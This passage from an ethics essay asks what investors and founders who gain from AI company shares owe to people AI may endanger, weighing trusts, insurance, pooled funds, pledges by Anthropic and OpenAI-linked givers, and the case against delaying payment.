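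Greta could set money aside for accidents that haven't happened yet. If she puts $7 million into a trust that earns 4% a year, it will hold about $15.3 million in twenty years. The trust shouldn't own AI shares, because an accident bad enough to ruin the company would also wipe out the money meant for the victims.

She could do more for them by buying insurance. At a fair price, $7 million would cover $700 million of damage from an accident with a 1 in 100 chance of happening. But the insurer has to survive the accident too, and no insurer could pay for damage on the scale of a world war.

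If twenty years pass without an accident, somebody has to decide what happens to the money in the trust. Butt would let Greta take it back, but Goodin and Barry would not. The trust's rules could avoid this dispute by naming another recipient from the start, such as a public body that works on prevention.

A shared pool would be cheaper to run than thousands of private trusts. Butt mentions that under some approaches to accident law, people likely to cause a certain kind of accident share its cost, as when motorists together pay for traffic accidents. A yearly charge of 0.1% on the shares of a company worth $1.5 trillion would raise $1.5 billion. But the charge would fall on whoever owned the shares that year, so investors like Greta, who sold after the price had risen, would pay nothing.

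Companies could also build up reserves themselves, and some have more legal freedom to do so than others. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its directors could therefore set money aside for future victims even if shareholders would rather have it.

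### What holders of AI shares have promised

People who own large stakes in AI companies have already promised to give away enormous sums. The table's Anthropic figures come mainly from Canelakes, who draws partly on *TechCrunch* estimates. The figures for the OpenAI Foundation's grants come from IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* report.

| Giver | Amount | Conditions |
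|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price | Not binding; recipients undecided; up to a year before they can sell |
| Anthropic's employees | About $23 billion in shares | Many can't sell or give most of their shares until spring |
| Anthropic, matching its employees | About $53 billion in shares | Three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, one for newer staff |
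| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company, about $74 billion | No timetable for payments |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion in grants approved over eight months | Several hundred million dollars paid so far |

The OpenAI Foundation has sped up its giving a great deal since 2025, when it gave about $41 million. But $1 billion in eight months is about $1.5 billion a year, less than 1% of its $167 billion in assets.

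The co-founders' pledge is proportionally far larger than anything the beneficiary pays principle requires of Greta. Her $7 million is about 8% of her gain, and $17.5 million would be 19%. But the co-founders may still owe as much as they pledged, or more, because they direct the work. If the work wrongs people, they owe what wrongdoers owe, which isn't capped at what they gained.

It also matters who gets the money. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, describes nonprofits in fields from global health to animal welfare hoping for a share. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that the windfall was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. These may well be the best uses of the money, but they wouldn't pay a debt to people whom AI companies have harmed or endangered. Parr is less strict and would let the money go to whichever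 victims of injustice have suffered most.

Some of the money is meant to address risks from AI. One of the OpenAI Foundation's three priority programs is "AI Resilience", which it describes as support for technical solutions that increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts this as policy spending, not charity. Of all these gifts, it is probably the closest to what Barry and Wiens would ask of shareholders, which is to press for reform. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. There are good reasons for that rule, since a company worth over a trillion dollars could buy a lot of influence, but it also prevents the fund from paying for campaigns for AI safeguards.

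None of these givers describes the money as a debt to people wronged by AI. The OpenAI Foundation explains its spending by its mission to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that "wealthy individuals have an obligation to help solve this problem", meaning AI's effects on the economy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, summarizes his view as applying specifically to people who are getting rich from AI. That is fairly close to the beneficiary pays principle, except that the obligation doesn't depend on anyone having been wronged.

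Another passage of the essay, which the blog *soup of numbers and operations* quotes, comes closer to describing a debt. Amodei recalls that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt "society had contributed enormously to their success" and that they needed to give back. This is a debt for help received, like what a successful musician might feel she owes her first teacher. Someone can feel it without believing he has harmed or endangered anyone. Amodei presumably doesn't think Anthropic is wronging the public, so he has no reason to describe the pledge as repayment for a wrong.

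In the same passage he writes that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only the wealth. Sataua explains that a co-founder who gives away 98% of her shares can remain in the group that casts 50.1% of the votes on most matters, although a separate trust can appoint a majority of the board.

In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. This is cautious legal language and weak evidence of what the co-founders believe. But a debtor can't cancel her own debt, and as things stand nobody whom AI has endangered could hold the co-founders to their pledges.

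### Keeping shares in order to give more later

Many of these people can't pay yet, because agreements made for the listing stop them from selling or giving away their shares. This is a good excuse until the agreements expire. Goodin and Barry ask beneficiaries to give up a gain "as soon as practicable" after learning that it came from a wrong, and for many Anthropic employees that means next spring.

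Some holders will want to wait because they expect the shares to rise. If Greta had kept her shares, she might argue that $7 million now could be $14 million in five years, and that everyone would be better off if she waited. This argument is reasonable for ordinary charity but much weaker for a debt, because she would be gambling with money she owes to others. *TechCrunch* estimated that Anthropic's fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were worth about $156 billion on the day of the listing, and Canelakes, using the same method, puts them at about $144 billion four days later.

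Greta could bear the risk herself by promising to pay at least $7 million whatever happens to the price, and to pass on any increase. She should probably add something for the delay. Goodin and Barry note that even someone who returns a thing may owe rent for the time she had it. At 5% a year, a five-year delay would raise the $7 million to about $8.9 million.

A guarantee doesn't help if the money comes too late. Safety research she pays for in 2031 can't improve a system the company releases in 2028. Waiting also makes her giving depend on the company's success. If the shares rise because the company skips more precautions, the extra money she gives in 2031 comes partly from a new wrong. A charity that keeps AI shares has a similar problem. If stricter safety rules halved the price of OpenAI's shares, they would also roughly halve the money the OpenAI Foundation has available for reducing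 risk, and the foundation controls the company that would have to follow those rules.

A holder who wants the shares to stay invested can still give up the gain by transferring them to an independent trust, even if the trust waits years to sell. Moskovitz has reportedly moved about $500 million of Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle. Others may use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. A donor can't take the money back, but the law doesn't require the fund to make payouts in any given year, so the people who are owed the money could wait indefinitely. Someone who keeps the shares in her own name under a revocable pledge hasn't yet given up anything.

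Waiting might still be justified in unusual cases. Goodin and Barry say only that a modest good is no excuse for keeping a tainted gain, and having $70 million instead of $7 million to spend on preventing a catastrophe would be more than a modest good. But Greta would need strong evidence, beyond the shares' past tenfold rise, that they would rise that much again and that the money would still arrive in time.
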